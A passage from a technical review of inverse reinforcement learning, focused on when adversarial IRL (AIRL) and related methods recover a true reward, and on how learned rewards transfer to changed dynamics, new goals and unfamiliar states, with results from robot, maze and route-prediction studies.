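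In 2017, Fu and colleagues tested AIRL on a small problem with 16 states, 4 actions and randomly drawn transitions. With a state-only g, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant. When g could also depend on the action, it recovered a shaped advantage instead.

### Worlds that are not decomposable

Gleave and Toyer give the example of a two-state world where the agent must switch states at every step. No state leads to both, so the two are not linked. The squares of the earlier chessboard are not all linked either, because each is linked only to squares of the same colour. In both cases, allowing the agent to stay where it is links all the states.

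Decomposability resembles the condition on loop lengths for an expert with a deadline, but it is stricter. Suppose A leads to B or C, B leads only to A, and C leads only to B. The loops have lengths two and three, so an expert with a long enough deadline would reveal the reward. But only B and C are linked, so decomposability fails. With γ at 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward of A, subtracting 1 from B and subtracting 0.1 from C produces changes that cancel around both loops. An expert without a deadline therefore behaves the same under both rewards. If a later version of this world let the agent stay at A, an agent with the altered reward would collect an extra 0.9 there at every step.

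According to Cao and colleagues, all such worlds contain a group of states that the agent always enters from certain states and never from the others. Here the group is B and C, which the agent always enters from A or C and never from B. The expert never chooses whether to enter the group, so its choices cannot show how much the group is worth.

It is hard to tell whether a realistic environment is decomposable. Fu and colleagues state that all the environments in their experiments are decomposable, but Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard simulated robots or Atari games are.

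### Choice and chance

Linked states are not enough to recover the true reward when outcomes are random. Cao and colleagues point out that an expert with only one available action reveals nothing about its reward, even when chance can take it from any state to any other and all the states are therefore linked. This is a counterexample to Theorem 5.1, which does not require outcomes to be deterministic.

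The same thing can happen when the expert has real choices. Suppose it moves between two rooms while the weather changes at random between sun and rain. Any combination of room and weather can follow any other, so every state is linked. But the expert behaves the same way whether it loves the sun or hates it, because its actions don't affect the weather. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a negative result for variables like this, whose dynamics do not depend on the agent's actions. Not knowing the expert's preference about the weather does no harm while the weather stays out of the agent's control, but it could matter a great deal if the agent could later travel somewhere sunnier.

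The proof of Theorem 5.1 fails at the step from actions to next states. When outcomes are random, an action can lead to several next states, so the equation contains the average of u over those states. Two actions must have the same average, but this doesn't require u to be the same in each state they might lead to. The problem also affects *f-IRL* (2020), a later method that learns a state-only reward without a separate shaping network, because it bases its claim of robustness on Theorem 5.1.

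Cao and colleagues give a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. Suppose that at least one state-only reward fits the expert's behaviour. Now try to assign a number u(s′) to every state so that, from each state s, all actions lead to the same average number:

Σ P(s′ | s, a) u(s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, b) u(s′) for all actions a and b.

The expert's behaviour identifies the reward up to a constant if and only if this requires giving every state the same number. In the weather example, we can instead assign 1 to sunny states and 0 to rainy ones, so the behaviour does not identify the reward up to a constant.

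When outcomes are certain, this test reduces to decomposability. Checking decomposability also works for random outcomes if each state has at least as many actions with independent effects as possible next states. The weather example doesn't meet this condition because it has two actions and four possible next states.

Even when the condition holds, weak control makes the reward hard to estimate. Suppose the reward in state 1 is 1.54 higher than in state 0, but staying and switching each work only 55% of the time and otherwise have the opposite effect. The expert then chooses the better action 53.5% of the time, compared with 80% when the actions always work. If we underestimate the 53.5% by two percentage points, our estimate of the reward difference is 0.65. When the actions always work, an error of the same size gives 1.41. Cao and colleagues note that a reward can be identifiable in principle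 while its estimate is still very sensitive to such errors.

### Preferences that are not state-only

Many preferences concern actions as well as states. Suppose that being in state 1 is worth 1.24 more than being in state 0, and that the effort of switching reduces the expert's reward by 0.5. The expert then switches out of state 0 about 71% of the time and stays in state 1 about 87% of the time. A state-only reward would need a difference of 0.98 between the two states' soft values to explain the first figure and 2.10 to explain the second, so no state-only reward fits both.

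Cao and colleagues prove that this test is general. A state-only reward exists only if one set of soft values explains the choices in every state. When none does, they suggest using the values that come closest and letting the reward depend on the action where necessary. In the effort example, the closest values differ by 1.54, and the resulting reward has exactly the right state difference of 1.24 and the right effort penalty of 0.5. This works only because switching takes the same effort in both directions. AIRL with a state-only g can't represent the effort, so it distorts the value of the states to fit the behaviour.

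Passing the test doesn't prove that the true reward is state-only. In the original two-state example, an expert might not care which state it is in and only prefer its usual action, with a reward of −0.22 for that action and −1.61 for the other. It would behave exactly like an expert whose reward is 1.54 higher in state 1 than in the other state, so we would wrongly infer that it wants to be in state 1.

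### AIRL when outcomes are random

The true reward can be identifiable even when AIRL cannot find it. Suppose staying and switching each work 90% of the time. Cao and colleagues' condition holds, and an expert that chooses the better action 80% of the time reveals a reward difference of 1.93. But once the learner matches the expert, the discriminator is optimal only when f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probability. When the expert tries to switch out of state 0, f should be −0.22 whether or not the switch works, because the outcome gives no further evidence of whether the expert or the learner was acting.

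AIRL's f is g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), which changes with the outcome unless h is the same in both states. But if h is the same, f cannot distinguish switching from staying, for which it should be −1.61. No choice of g and h therefore makes f both independent of the outcome and different for the two actions. Fu and colleagues suggest viewing f as a single-sample estimate of the advantage, but their recovery theorem does not cover this case.

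*Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaces h(s′) with its average over the possible next states, estimated with a learned model of the dynamics. This removes the contradiction, and the method outperformed earlier ones on simulated locomotion tasks with random outcomes. However, its reward term can depend on the action, which brings back the original ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* also notes that a better treatment of chance does not by itself identify the reward. Combining the averaged h with a state-only g would allow the correct solution in this example.

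*Deep PQR* (2020) doesn't require a state-only reward or outcomes to be certain. It instead assumes that the reward of one action is already known, which is the same normalisation economists use. This guarantees recovery of the true reward if the assumed values are right, so the better approach is the one whose assumption is easier to defend. We might have a good idea of what doing nothing is worth to a person who clearly has that option, while a state-only reward may be more plausible for a robot reaching a target.

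### The expert and the end of training

The theorems also assume that the expert is soft-optimal. If the expert's temperature differs from the assumed one, the state-only reward is only rescaled, and it still gives the same predictions for another expert with the original expert's temperature. Other kinds of noise cause worse errors. Suppose the expert knows which action is better but slips 20% of the time, however much is at stake. We would infer a difference of 1.54 between the two states whether the true difference was 0.1 or 10. The states would be ranked correctly, but the size of the difference would be wrong, which matters when an agent has to trade this reward off against something else.

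The theorem for AIRL also assumes that the learner matches the expert by the end of training, but Fu and colleagues did not prove that this happens. The theorem does not bound the error if the learner only nearly matches the expert. The paper defines disentanglement as an exact match between policies and leaves a version that measures suboptimality to future work.

Episodes that end cause another problem. Gleave and Toyer point out that AIRL's training objective sums over steps without discounting, so it needs episodes to end, but the discriminator is never given the state after the end and cannot learn its reward. If that reward is then set to zero, the unknown constant can make an agent finish too early or too late.

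### Do large worlds satisfy the condition automatically?

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that decomposability is too strict and hard to check, and propose a condition that they say almost always holds when there are many states. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the expert's policy, averaged over its actions, and let I be the identity matrix. The condition is that the rank of P − I (its number of linearly independent rows) is one less than the number of states.

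Their proof starts from the same equation as before. Let b(s) be the error in the learned reward, r′(s) − r(s). For every action, b(s) equals γ times the average of u over the next states, minus u(s). Averaging this over the expert's actions gives

(γP − I)u = b.

They then let γ approach 1. If P − I has the required rank, the only solutions of (P − I)u = 0 are constants, so they conclude that u and b are both constant.

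This conclusion does not follow. The equation (P − I)u = 0 describes the case where b is zero, meaning that the learned reward is already correct, but b is unknown in the equation that needs to be solved. For any discount factor below 1, γP − I is invertible because each row of γP sums to less than 1. Every possible error b therefore has some u that satisfies the equation, so the equation doesn't rule out any errors. Setting γ to 1 would hardly help, since it would only require b to average zero over the expert's long-run visits.

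Theorem 5.1 works by comparing the actions available in the same state, and averaging over actions removes those comparisons from P. The rank of P − I instead shows whether the expert's long-run behaviour settles into a single set of states or can get stuck in one of several.

In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an earlier version of the argument. In their example, a middle state leads to itself and to two outer states with probability 1/3 each, and the agent stays in whichever outer state it reaches. The rank condition fails, and they conclude that AIRL cannot recover the reward. But if the expert has three actions, one for each destination, and uses them equally often, then a state-only reward must be equal in all three states, which identifies it up to a constant. If chance picks the destination instead, the expert's behaviour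 reveals nothing about the reward. P is the same in both cases, so no condition on P alone can distinguish them.

| World | All states linked? | Rank condition holds? | Does behaviour identify a state-only reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states, stay or switch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chessboard, must move each step | No | Yes | No |
| Two rooms with random weather | Yes | Yes | No |
| Three destinations, expert chooses | Yes | No | Yes |
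| Three destinations, chance chooses | Yes | No | No |

Zhang and colleagues treat P as a random matrix to show that their condition usually holds. They draw each row from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which makes every list of probabilities that adds up to 1 equally likely. They prove that as the number of states n grows, P − I has one singular value equal to 0 and all the others within roughly n^(−1/4) of 1. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions, and the number of non-zero ones is the rank. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states were consistent with the proof.

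The rank part of this result holds at any size, because in such a matrix every state can lead to every other. The remaining singular values are close to 1 because the next state is almost uniformly random wherever the agent is, so P − I is close to −I in nearly every direction. Actions hardly matter in such an environment. Suppose there are 2,500 states whose rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and we draw the effects of two actions independently in this way. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the expert would typically choose the better action only about 50.6% of the time, so recovering the reward from its behaviour would take an enormous amount of data.

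Real dynamics are also much more local. In a maze of 50 by 50 squares, an agent can reach at most five squares in one step, so almost every entry in P is zero. Zhang and colleagues extend their theorem to obstacles, but only when these affect a few rows, and they name this restriction as a subject for future work. In their simulations, the singular values moved further from 1 as the barriers got wider. Local movement can bring some singular values close to 0. For a walker that steps left or right at random around a ring of 2,500 states, the smallest non-zero singular value of P − I is about 0.000003.

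Zhang and colleagues infer from their theory that when AIRL's rewards transfer poorly, the cause is the reinforcement learning algorithm used with AIRL, not AIRL itself. The rank argument does not support this inference. They also argue separately, again from theory, that off-policy algorithms, which learn from data collected by a different policy, have noisier updates and so recover the reward less reliably. They report experiments comparing off-policy and on-policy algorithms.

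## Do the learned rewards survive a change of dynamics?

If the conditions of the identification theorems hold, a state-only reward should keep working when the dynamics change. Fu and colleagues checked this in 2017 with three transfer tests of AIRL, scoring each new policy by the true reward.

The first test used the random problems with 16 states and 4 actions in which state-only AIRL had recovered the true reward. The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it acts in one particular state, and 0 elsewhere. Fu and colleagues then drew new transition probabilities and trained new policies under them. A policy trained on the state-only reward did as well as one trained on the true reward. When the learned reward could also depend on the action, a policy trained on it was only slightly better than choosing at random.

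### A moved wall and a disabled robot

The other two tests used simulated physics. In the maze, a point has to get round a wall to reach a goal. The way round is on the left during training and on the right during the test, but the goal does not move.

The "ant" is a four-legged robot that has to run forwards. After learning the reward, Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled its two front legs. The disabled joints are about 150 times harder to move than the others (Arnob, 2020, *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The healthy ant runs sideways, which the disabled one cannot do. With the learned reward, the disabled ant instead turns around and crawls backwards, as shown on a web page by Fu, Luo and Levine.

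The scores below are averages over five runs, and higher is better. Fu and colleagues trained every policy with TRPO. GAN-GCL is the earlier adversarial method that classifies whole paths.

| | Maze with moved wall | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
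| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL policy, copied from training | −29.9 | −58.8 |

On the maze, a policy trained on the state-only reward closed 98% of the gap between the copied GAIL policy and a policy trained on the true reward. On the ant, it closed only about half the gap and scored 41% as much as the policy trained on the true reward. Fu and colleagues describe the behaviour in their transfer tests as "optimal or near-optimal", which fits the maze but not the ant. They do not report how much the five runs varied.

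Comparing the two versions of AIRL is most informative, because they differ only in whether the reward can depend on the action. With a state-action reward, the agent in the maze tried to follow its old route, which the wall now blocked. GAN-GCL's scores are weak evidence about transfer, since that method did poorly even on the original tasks.

### Rewards that include the cost of actions

The ant's true reward includes a penalty for large torques, which a state-only reward cannot represent. In *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018) argue that this explains AIRL's shortfall. They repeated the maze and ant tests, again with five runs each. The table gives averages and standard deviations.

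| | Maze with moved wall | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −4.98 ± 0.29 | 432.7 ± 14.4 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.07 ± 0.50 | 175.5 ± 27.3 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −19.28 ± 2.03 | 46.1 ± 14.4 |
| Empowerment-regularised AIRL | −7.01 ± 0.61 | 348.4 ± 43.2 |

State-only AIRL again earned 41% of the true reward's score on the ant, so an independent group reproduced the 2017 result closely. Qureshi and colleagues saw the disabled ant move aggressively and sometimes flip over after a few steps, as one would expect if nothing in the reward discourages large torques. However, their version of state-only AIRL may not have been well tuned. On the training tasks it reached only 6% of the expert's score on Half-Cheetah and 29% on the healthy ant, compared with 49% and 71% in 2017. (They gave it 20 demonstrations instead of 50.)

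Qureshi and colleagues' own method lets the reward depend on the action, and it reached 81% of the true reward's score on the ant. It uses empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's choice of action influences its next state. An estimate of empowerment, Φ, replaces AIRL's shaping function h. They train Φ on the learner's behaviour, separately from the discriminator, so the training cannot freely shift value between Φ and the reward. They also add a term to the policy's objective that favours states with high empowerment, which is meant to stop the learner from copying the demonstrations too narrowly.

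It is unclear why this should recover the true reward. If the learner matches the expert and outcomes are certain, the learned reward is

r(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) − γΦ(s′) + Φ(s).

This is Cao and colleagues' formula for the rewards that fit an expert's behaviour, with empowerment replacing the unknown value function v. It gives the true reward only if the expert's soft value equals empowerment up to a constant. In the maze, the goal is the most valuable place, but the agent has no more influence over its next state there than in any other open spot. The good maze score must therefore have some other cause, and the result needs an independent replication.

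### Hiding the dynamics from the discriminator

*Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (Luo, Cao and Yu, 2022) also allows the reward to depend on the action. Its method, DARL, builds on the idea that a discriminator can add the shaping term γΦ(s′) to a state-action reward only if it can infer the next state s′. DARL passes the state and the action through separate encoders before they reach the discriminator. Another network predicts the next state from the encoded pair, and the encoders are trained to make the real next state no easier to predict than one drawn at random from the data.

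DARL cannot remove all information about the next state, because a robot's next state is nearly the same as its current one, and removing it all would also remove most of what the reward depends on. A weight η controls how much information the encoders discard. Luo and colleagues found that the results are sensitive to η, and they offer no proof that the resulting reward is the true one.

The other half of the method addresses the discriminator's tendency to forget the mistakes of early policies. Luo and colleagues showed this with GAIL on Half-Cheetah, where the final discriminator gave higher rewards to data from poor policies than to data from good ones. To counter this, DARL saves its discriminator every 5 rounds over 500 rounds of training and averages the rewards from all the saved copies.

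Luo and colleagues tested DARL on four simulated robots by changing gravity from about half to nearly twice its normal strength. New policies had to work under 20 different gravity values. To measure how well a reward guides learning, they compared each policy with the next one in the same training run and counted how often the learned and true rewards ranked the two in the same order. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

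| | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARL | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.42 |

The gap is large, but this measure favours rewards that already work. Each method is scored on policies trained on its own reward, and policies that improve steadily are easier to rank consistently than policies that barely change. The new policies' scores under the true reward are better evidence. Policies trained on DARL's reward came close to those trained on the true reward and did at least as well as a copied GAIL policy, while AIRL's rewards failed to produce a useful policy. When Luo and colleagues also changed the damping in the robots' joints, DARL's ant did much worse than the copied policy.

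AIRL was at a disadvantage in this comparison. The demonstrations came from a deterministic expert, but AIRL's derivation requires an expert that takes every action with nonzero probability. Luo and colleagues used a neural network with three hidden layers for AIRL's reward, whereas Fu and colleagues used a linear function, which could absorb less shaping. They also set η separately for each robot, at values from 0.0003 to 1, but kept AIRL's settings the same throughout. Without the true reward, a DARL user would have no transfer scores to guide the choice of η. Still, their state-only AIRL imitated the expert well on three of the four robots in the original environments, so its poor transfer is unlikely to be due to a broken implementation.

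### AIRL with a newer optimiser

TRPO needs a lot of interaction with the environment, and many later researchers replaced it with soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. It is off-policy, which means it can reuse data from earlier policies, so it usually needs far fewer samples.

Arnob combined SAC with AIRL and ran each test ten times. Policies trained on the learned reward solved the maze with the moved wall, though results varied widely between runs. Starting the new policy from varied positions reduced this variation. The learned reward failed on the disabled ant. SAC scored 1,089 on the same ant when given the true reward, so the ant's body did not prevent SAC from learning to move it. Arnob suggests that the body of the 2017 ant may still have favoured the original method. Arnob did not run the original AIRL in these transfer tests, and used a single run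 with the healthy ant to choose how to compute the policy's reward.

The score of 1,089 also suggests that TRPO, not the disabled ant, limited the 2017 score for the true reward to 315.5. A score with a learned reward is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also train on the true reward with the same optimiser.

*f-IRL* (2020) lacks this comparison in its own ant test. The f-IRL method adjusts a state-only reward until a soft-optimal agent visits each state about as often as the expert does. It scored 141.1 on the disabled ant. Maximum-entropy IRL with a state-only neural network scored 145.5. The paper compares these results with 130.3 for AIRL and 315.5 for the true reward, but both of those numbers come from the 2017 experiments with TRPO, while the new methods used SAC. If the two ants were set up alike, f-IRL earned only about 13% of what SAC achieved with the true reward in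 Arnob's experiments. (The paper's score for the copied GAIL policy, −29.9, matches the 2017 result for the maze and not the one for the ant, so it is probably a transcription error.)

With a reward that depended only on the state, maximum-entropy IRL did about as well as AIRL, even though it has no discriminator that separates reward from shaping. The restriction to states may therefore matter more for transfer than adversarial training.

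The f-IRL team used the 2017 score for AIRL because their own runs could not match it. They had rebuilt AIRL with SAC, and even on the training tasks it reached at most 19% of the expert's return, despite what they call "tremendous tuning". They also trained a new policy on AIRL's reward for Half-Cheetah without changing the environment. That policy's return was slightly negative, while f-IRL's reward produced a policy as good as the expert. This version of AIRL had already failed to imitate the expert, so its failure here is poor evidence about the rewards a working version would learn.

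### Is the policy optimiser to blame?

Zhang and colleagues (2024) attribute AIRL's poor transfer to the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm. They recommend learning the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a relative of TRPO that learns from data collected by its current policy, and then training the new policy with SAC.

To test this, they learned rewards with PPO and with SAC, then used both algorithms to train new policies on each reward. They tested five changes of environment, with five runs each. Two were the original maze and ant tests, two ended in a more complicated maze, and the fifth gave the ant legs twice as long.

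They report the results as learning curves, without a table of scores. Rewards learned with PPO and reused with SAC did best overall and, they say, came close to the true reward in all five cases. When reused with PPO, the same rewards also did well in the original maze test but less well elsewhere. Rewards learned with SAC did poorly whichever algorithm reused them.

In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper on the same experiments, Zhang and colleagues also tested rewards from six points late in training and found that they all transferred consistently. But the plots suggest that, for the ant with longer legs, policies trained on the learned rewards still scored lower than one trained on the true reward. The scale runs to 3,000 in the main comparison, which includes the policy trained on the true reward, but only to 1,750 in the plot of the six learned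 rewards.

The comparison between rewards learned with PPO and with SAC is convincing on these tasks, because Zhang and colleagues trained the new policies with the same algorithm in both cases. The evidence against using PPO in the new environment is weaker. They trained on the true reward only with SAC, and they gave every new policy just one million samples, so PPO may have learned too slowly even from a good reward.

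Their experiments also show that good imitation does not guarantee a good reward. AIRL with SAC imitated experts well when the policy got several updates for each discriminator update, but the rewards learned this way transferred poorly.

Zhang and colleagues give two explanations for this. In the earlier paper, they attribute it to SAC's entropy bonus. They derive an extra term in the learned reward that depends on the policy's randomness, and therefore on the training dynamics. But this term appears only because they use ordinary values for the true reward and soft values for the learned one. If the expert is soft-optimal, as AIRL assumes, both rewards have soft values and the extra term cancels.

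Their later paper instead attributes SAC's worse rewards to noise in off-policy learning. It analyses updates that weight each sample by the ratio of the action's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that collected the data. These ratios vary more as the two policies drift apart. However, SAC does not use them in its value updates, while PPO does use them but limits their effect. The analysis therefore does not explain why SAC in particular would learn worse rewards.

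Another possibility is that AIRL with SAC counts the entropy bonus twice. The reward that AIRL gives the policy, f − log π, already contains an entropy bonus with a temperature of 1, and SAC adds its own. Suppose an expert chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and SAC has a temperature of 0.2. The total temperature is then 1.2, so even with the correct f, the learner settles at probabilities of 0.76 and 0.24. In a larger environment, the learner would also visit states at different rates from the expert, and f would contain a correction for this difference. That correction would depend on the training dynamics.

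Arnob's experiments offer some support for this explanation. Imitation was best when SAC received the learned reward directly, without the −log π term. But the reward still failed to transfer to the disabled ant, so double counting cannot be the only problem. Arnob also used a temperature of 0.2 for the healthy ant instead of the 1 that AIRL's formula requires, which again prevents an exact match.

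An off-policy algorithm without an entropy bonus could help separate these explanations. Zhang and colleagues tried one, TD3, but it had vanishing gradients and could not imitate the expert well enough to be useful.

### A small set of similar tasks

Most of this evidence comes from two tasks, the maze and the ant. Qureshi and colleagues and Arnob reused both, *f-IRL* reused the ant, and Zhang and colleagues added variants of each. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) also used the healthy and disabled ants. It tested reward transfer, and it also tested running IRL directly on the disabled ant with demonstrations from the healthy one. The second approach can adapt the reward to the new body, but it requires running IRL again for every change.

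Luo and colleagues add three more robots, which also have to move forwards. So apart from the small random problems, the true reward in every test mainly concerned either reaching a fixed point or moving in a fixed direction. A state-only reward suits such goals. For example, the ant's state includes its forward speed, so even a linear reward can represent most of the goal with a single weight.

The physics simulators are also deterministic, which is the case that AIRL's recovery theorem covers. The maze and robot tests therefore don't measure how well these rewards transfer when outcomes depend heavily on chance. All the experts were programs, and none of the new policies controlled a physical machine.

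## Do the learned rewards hold in unfamiliar states and for new goals?

Researchers can also test a learned reward by keeping the dynamics the same but giving the agent a new starting state, a new goal, or a route through states the expert never visited. Potential shaping matters much less here, because it leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged unless the dynamics or the discount factor change. The main problem is that the demonstrations may contain no information about the new states.

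### New trips on a known map

The best evidence that maximum-entropy IRL can predict people's choices in new situations comes from a 2008 study of taxi drivers. Ziebart and colleagues recorded 25 drivers in Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, over more than 100,000 miles. They modelled the road network as a deterministic MDP whose states were over 300,000 road segments. A route's reward was a weighted sum of 22 features, such as miles of interstate, miles of two-lane road and the number of hard left turns. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from the start and destination alone.

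| Method | Share of route distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% of the distance correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Margin method | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Step-by-step rule | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The margin method looks for costs that make the driver's route better than all others by a margin. Maximum entropy's lead over each rival is statistically significant, but much of the accuracy comes from the map. A model that learned nothing from the drivers and assumed they took the fastest route got 43% of trips nearly right.

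*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a companion paper on the same drivers, shows that IRL predicted their routes better than copying their past turns did. The copying baseline recorded which way drivers had turned at each junction on the way to each part of the city. Dividing the city into smaller parts gave this baseline more exact information about the destination, but its accuracy at predicting the next turn fell from 85.8% to 59.3% because too few past trips matched each case. Maximum-entropy IRL used the exact destination and predicted 91.0% of turns correctly, or 93.2% with the time of day and traffic reports included. It also got 61% of whole routes nearly right, compared with 30% for copying and 44% for assuming that drivers took the fastest route.

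That 61% is higher than the first paper's 53%, but the second model learned from 80% of the trips instead of 20%, used the time and traffic information, and gave each road segment its own adjustable cost.

Road features make this kind of prediction possible because what the algorithm learns about one road applies to all similar roads. If drivers avoid narrow streets in one district, the algorithm learns a lower reward for narrow streets everywhere, including those no driver in the data has used. If the map is known, a planner can then find the best route between any two points without further training.

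The algorithm is also given the destination, so it only has to infer what the driver wants to avoid on the way. This makes shaping harmless even when the destination changes. Without discounting, a potential Φ adds the same amount, Φ(destination) − Φ(start), to every route for a given trip, so it can't change which route is best.

Both papers split their data by trip rather than by area, so most roads in the test trips probably also appeared in training. The results are therefore strong evidence about new trips in a familiar city but weaker evidence about a new city.

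### Roads that nobody in the data has driven

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), a much larger study, provides some evidence about new areas. The reward was learned from 110 million recorded trips on a road network with about 200 million states, then tested on 10 million trips from other dates. The baseline was the fastest route, with hand-set penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Worldwide, the baseline matched 42.8% of drivers' routes exactly and the learned reward matched 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, tested in a smaller region, the gain was about 24%.

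The method behind these figures generalises maximum-entropy IRL. It assumes that the driver weighs up all routes soft-optimally for the next few steps and then follows the single best route to the destination. With unlimited soft steps it is the same as maximum-entropy IRL, and with one it is the same as the step-by-step rule. It worked best with ten soft steps, when it trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL. In nine test cities, though, it was barely more accurate, matching 50.3% of car routes compared with 50.1% for maximum-entropy IRL with the same kind of reward.

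The form of the reward made a larger difference. The table shows the new method's results for cars in the nine cities.

| Reward | Routes matched exactly |
|---|---|
| Fastest route with hand-set penalties | 42.7% |
| Linear in road features | 45.5% |
| Neural network on road features | 46.3% |
| Neural network plus a separate number for each road segment | 50.3% |

Features alone achieved just under half of the full gain. The rest required a separate reward value for each road segment (360 million worldwide), and these values are useless on roads outside the data. Some of them don't describe preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a popular route as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the algorithm compensated by giving the gated segment a large positive reward. This improves predictions on that road but doesn't show that drivers prefer gated roads.

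The researchers also trained a separate reward for each region and tested it in the others. Each reward was less accurate outside its home region, which they attribute to local preferences. This was one reason they rejected training a reward in one small area and using it worldwide.

### Rewards that are high only along the demonstrations

The taxi model learned from thousands of trips and used only 22 features. With few demonstrations and no hand-chosen features, the algorithm has much less information for estimating rewards in unfamiliar states. If each state has its own reward, maximum-entropy IRL never changes the reward of a state that neither the expert nor the learner visits. A neural network assigns a reward to such a state, but that reward depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

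In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that the maximum-entropy objective itself encourages poor extrapolation. It trains the reward network to separate expert behaviour from other behaviour, and the simplest way to do this is to make the reward high along the demonstrated paths and low everywhere else. Such a reward is enough for imitation, but it doesn't show a new agent that starts away from those paths which way to go.

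Their alternative judges a reward by the policy that it produces. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and score the states it visits with the current reward.
2. Improve the policy on those scores with one step of PPO.
3. In the demonstrated states, measure the squared difference between the updated policy's actions and the expert's.
4. Calculate how each parameter of the reward affected this difference through the policy update, and adjust the reward to make the difference smaller.

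If the updated policy still turns left where the expert turned right, the reward changes so that the next update pushes the policy towards turning right. As the learner explores, it passes through states outside the demonstrations, where the reward has to guide it well enough to match the expert.

Szot and colleagues first tested learned rewards in unfamiliar states using a point that moves across a plane to a goal at the centre, with four demonstrations arriving from different directions. AIRL learned a reward shaped like an X, high along the four paths and uniformly low between them. BC-IRL learned a reward that increased steadily towards the goal from every side. They then trained new policies on each reward, starting from points between the arms of the X. The final squared distance to the goal averaged 0.04 for BC-IRL, 0.36 for exact maximum-entropy IRL and 0.53 for AIRL.

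These averages are uncertain because each method had only three runs. AIRL's average has a standard error of 0.78, so some of its runs must have gone far better than others. AIRL's reward was also highest in almost the right place. When Szot and colleagues trained the new policy for three times as long, it found the centre of the X and finished at a squared distance of 0.08. On this task, AIRL had roughly the right goal, but its reward gave a learner little help in finding it. A designer could regard that as a problem of training speed, but longer training would not correct a wrong goal.

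In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to reach a point that changed from one episode to the next. Szot and colleagues gave 100 demonstrations with goals inside a cube 0.2 metres wide, then tested goals in larger cubes, excluding the region used in training. The largest cube was 0.55 metres wide and had about 21 times the original volume. The table gives success rates, averaged over three runs.

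| | 0.25 m cube | 0.4 m cube | 0.55 m cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| New policy, BC-IRL reward | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| New policy, AIRL reward | 98% | 88% | 34% |
| BC-IRL's own policy, copied | 87% | 70% | 49% |
| AIRL's own policy, copied | 74% | 58% | 42% |
| GAIL policy, copied | 76% | 54% | 42% |

For modest changes, the rewards learned by AIRL and BC-IRL both transferred better than any copied policy, as expected from the argument for IRL. In the largest cube, AIRL's reward did slightly worse than its own copied policy, while BC-IRL's reward was still clearly useful.

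Results from a third task, with a three-fingered robot and a single demonstration, support BC-IRL less clearly. BC-IRL's final error was about half of AIRL's, but AIRL's error stayed at about 0.012 metres however widely the researchers varied the starting position. AIRL was less accurate on this task from the outset, so the gap is not evidence that AIRL's reward generalises worse.

These experiments don't show that the maximum-entropy objective always leads to narrow rewards. The bowl and the X can both explain four paths to the centre, and a reward built on distance to the goal would be a bowl under any objective. The taxi study had that kind of structure, unlike the point task. BC-IRL also isn't guaranteed to find the expert's true reward. It favours rewards that train one particular learner well, which may include shaping that suits that learner.

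### Borrowing from related goals

If an expert's goals differ from task to task but have something in common, an algorithm can use the old tasks to learn a new one. Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this by adding a penalty to the usual objective. Each task i has its own reward weights θ_i, and the gradient for that task becomes

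(expert's feature counts) − (policy's feature counts) − λ(θ_i − θ̄),

where θ̄ is the average of the weights over all tasks and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The last term pulls every task towards the average, so a task with few demonstrations borrows most of its reward from the others.

The test used a 9 by 9 grid whose squares contained dirt, grass, lava, gold or silver. One expert liked silver, another liked gold and a third liked both, but all three agreed about everything else. The algorithm had to learn a separate reward for every square, with no information about what the squares contained. It received 1,000 paths from each of two experts and a few from the third. After two paths from the third expert, the learned reward led to near-optimal behaviour in all five runs. Ordinary maximum-causal-entropy IRL, which was trained only on the third expert's paths, needed at least 50 of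 them even in its best run.

Without any paths from the third expert, every method failed when that expert liked only gold or only silver. This is expected, because knowing that other people avoid lava doesn't show whether this expert prefers gold. The related tasks made a new goal much easier to learn, but the algorithm still had to see someone pursue it.

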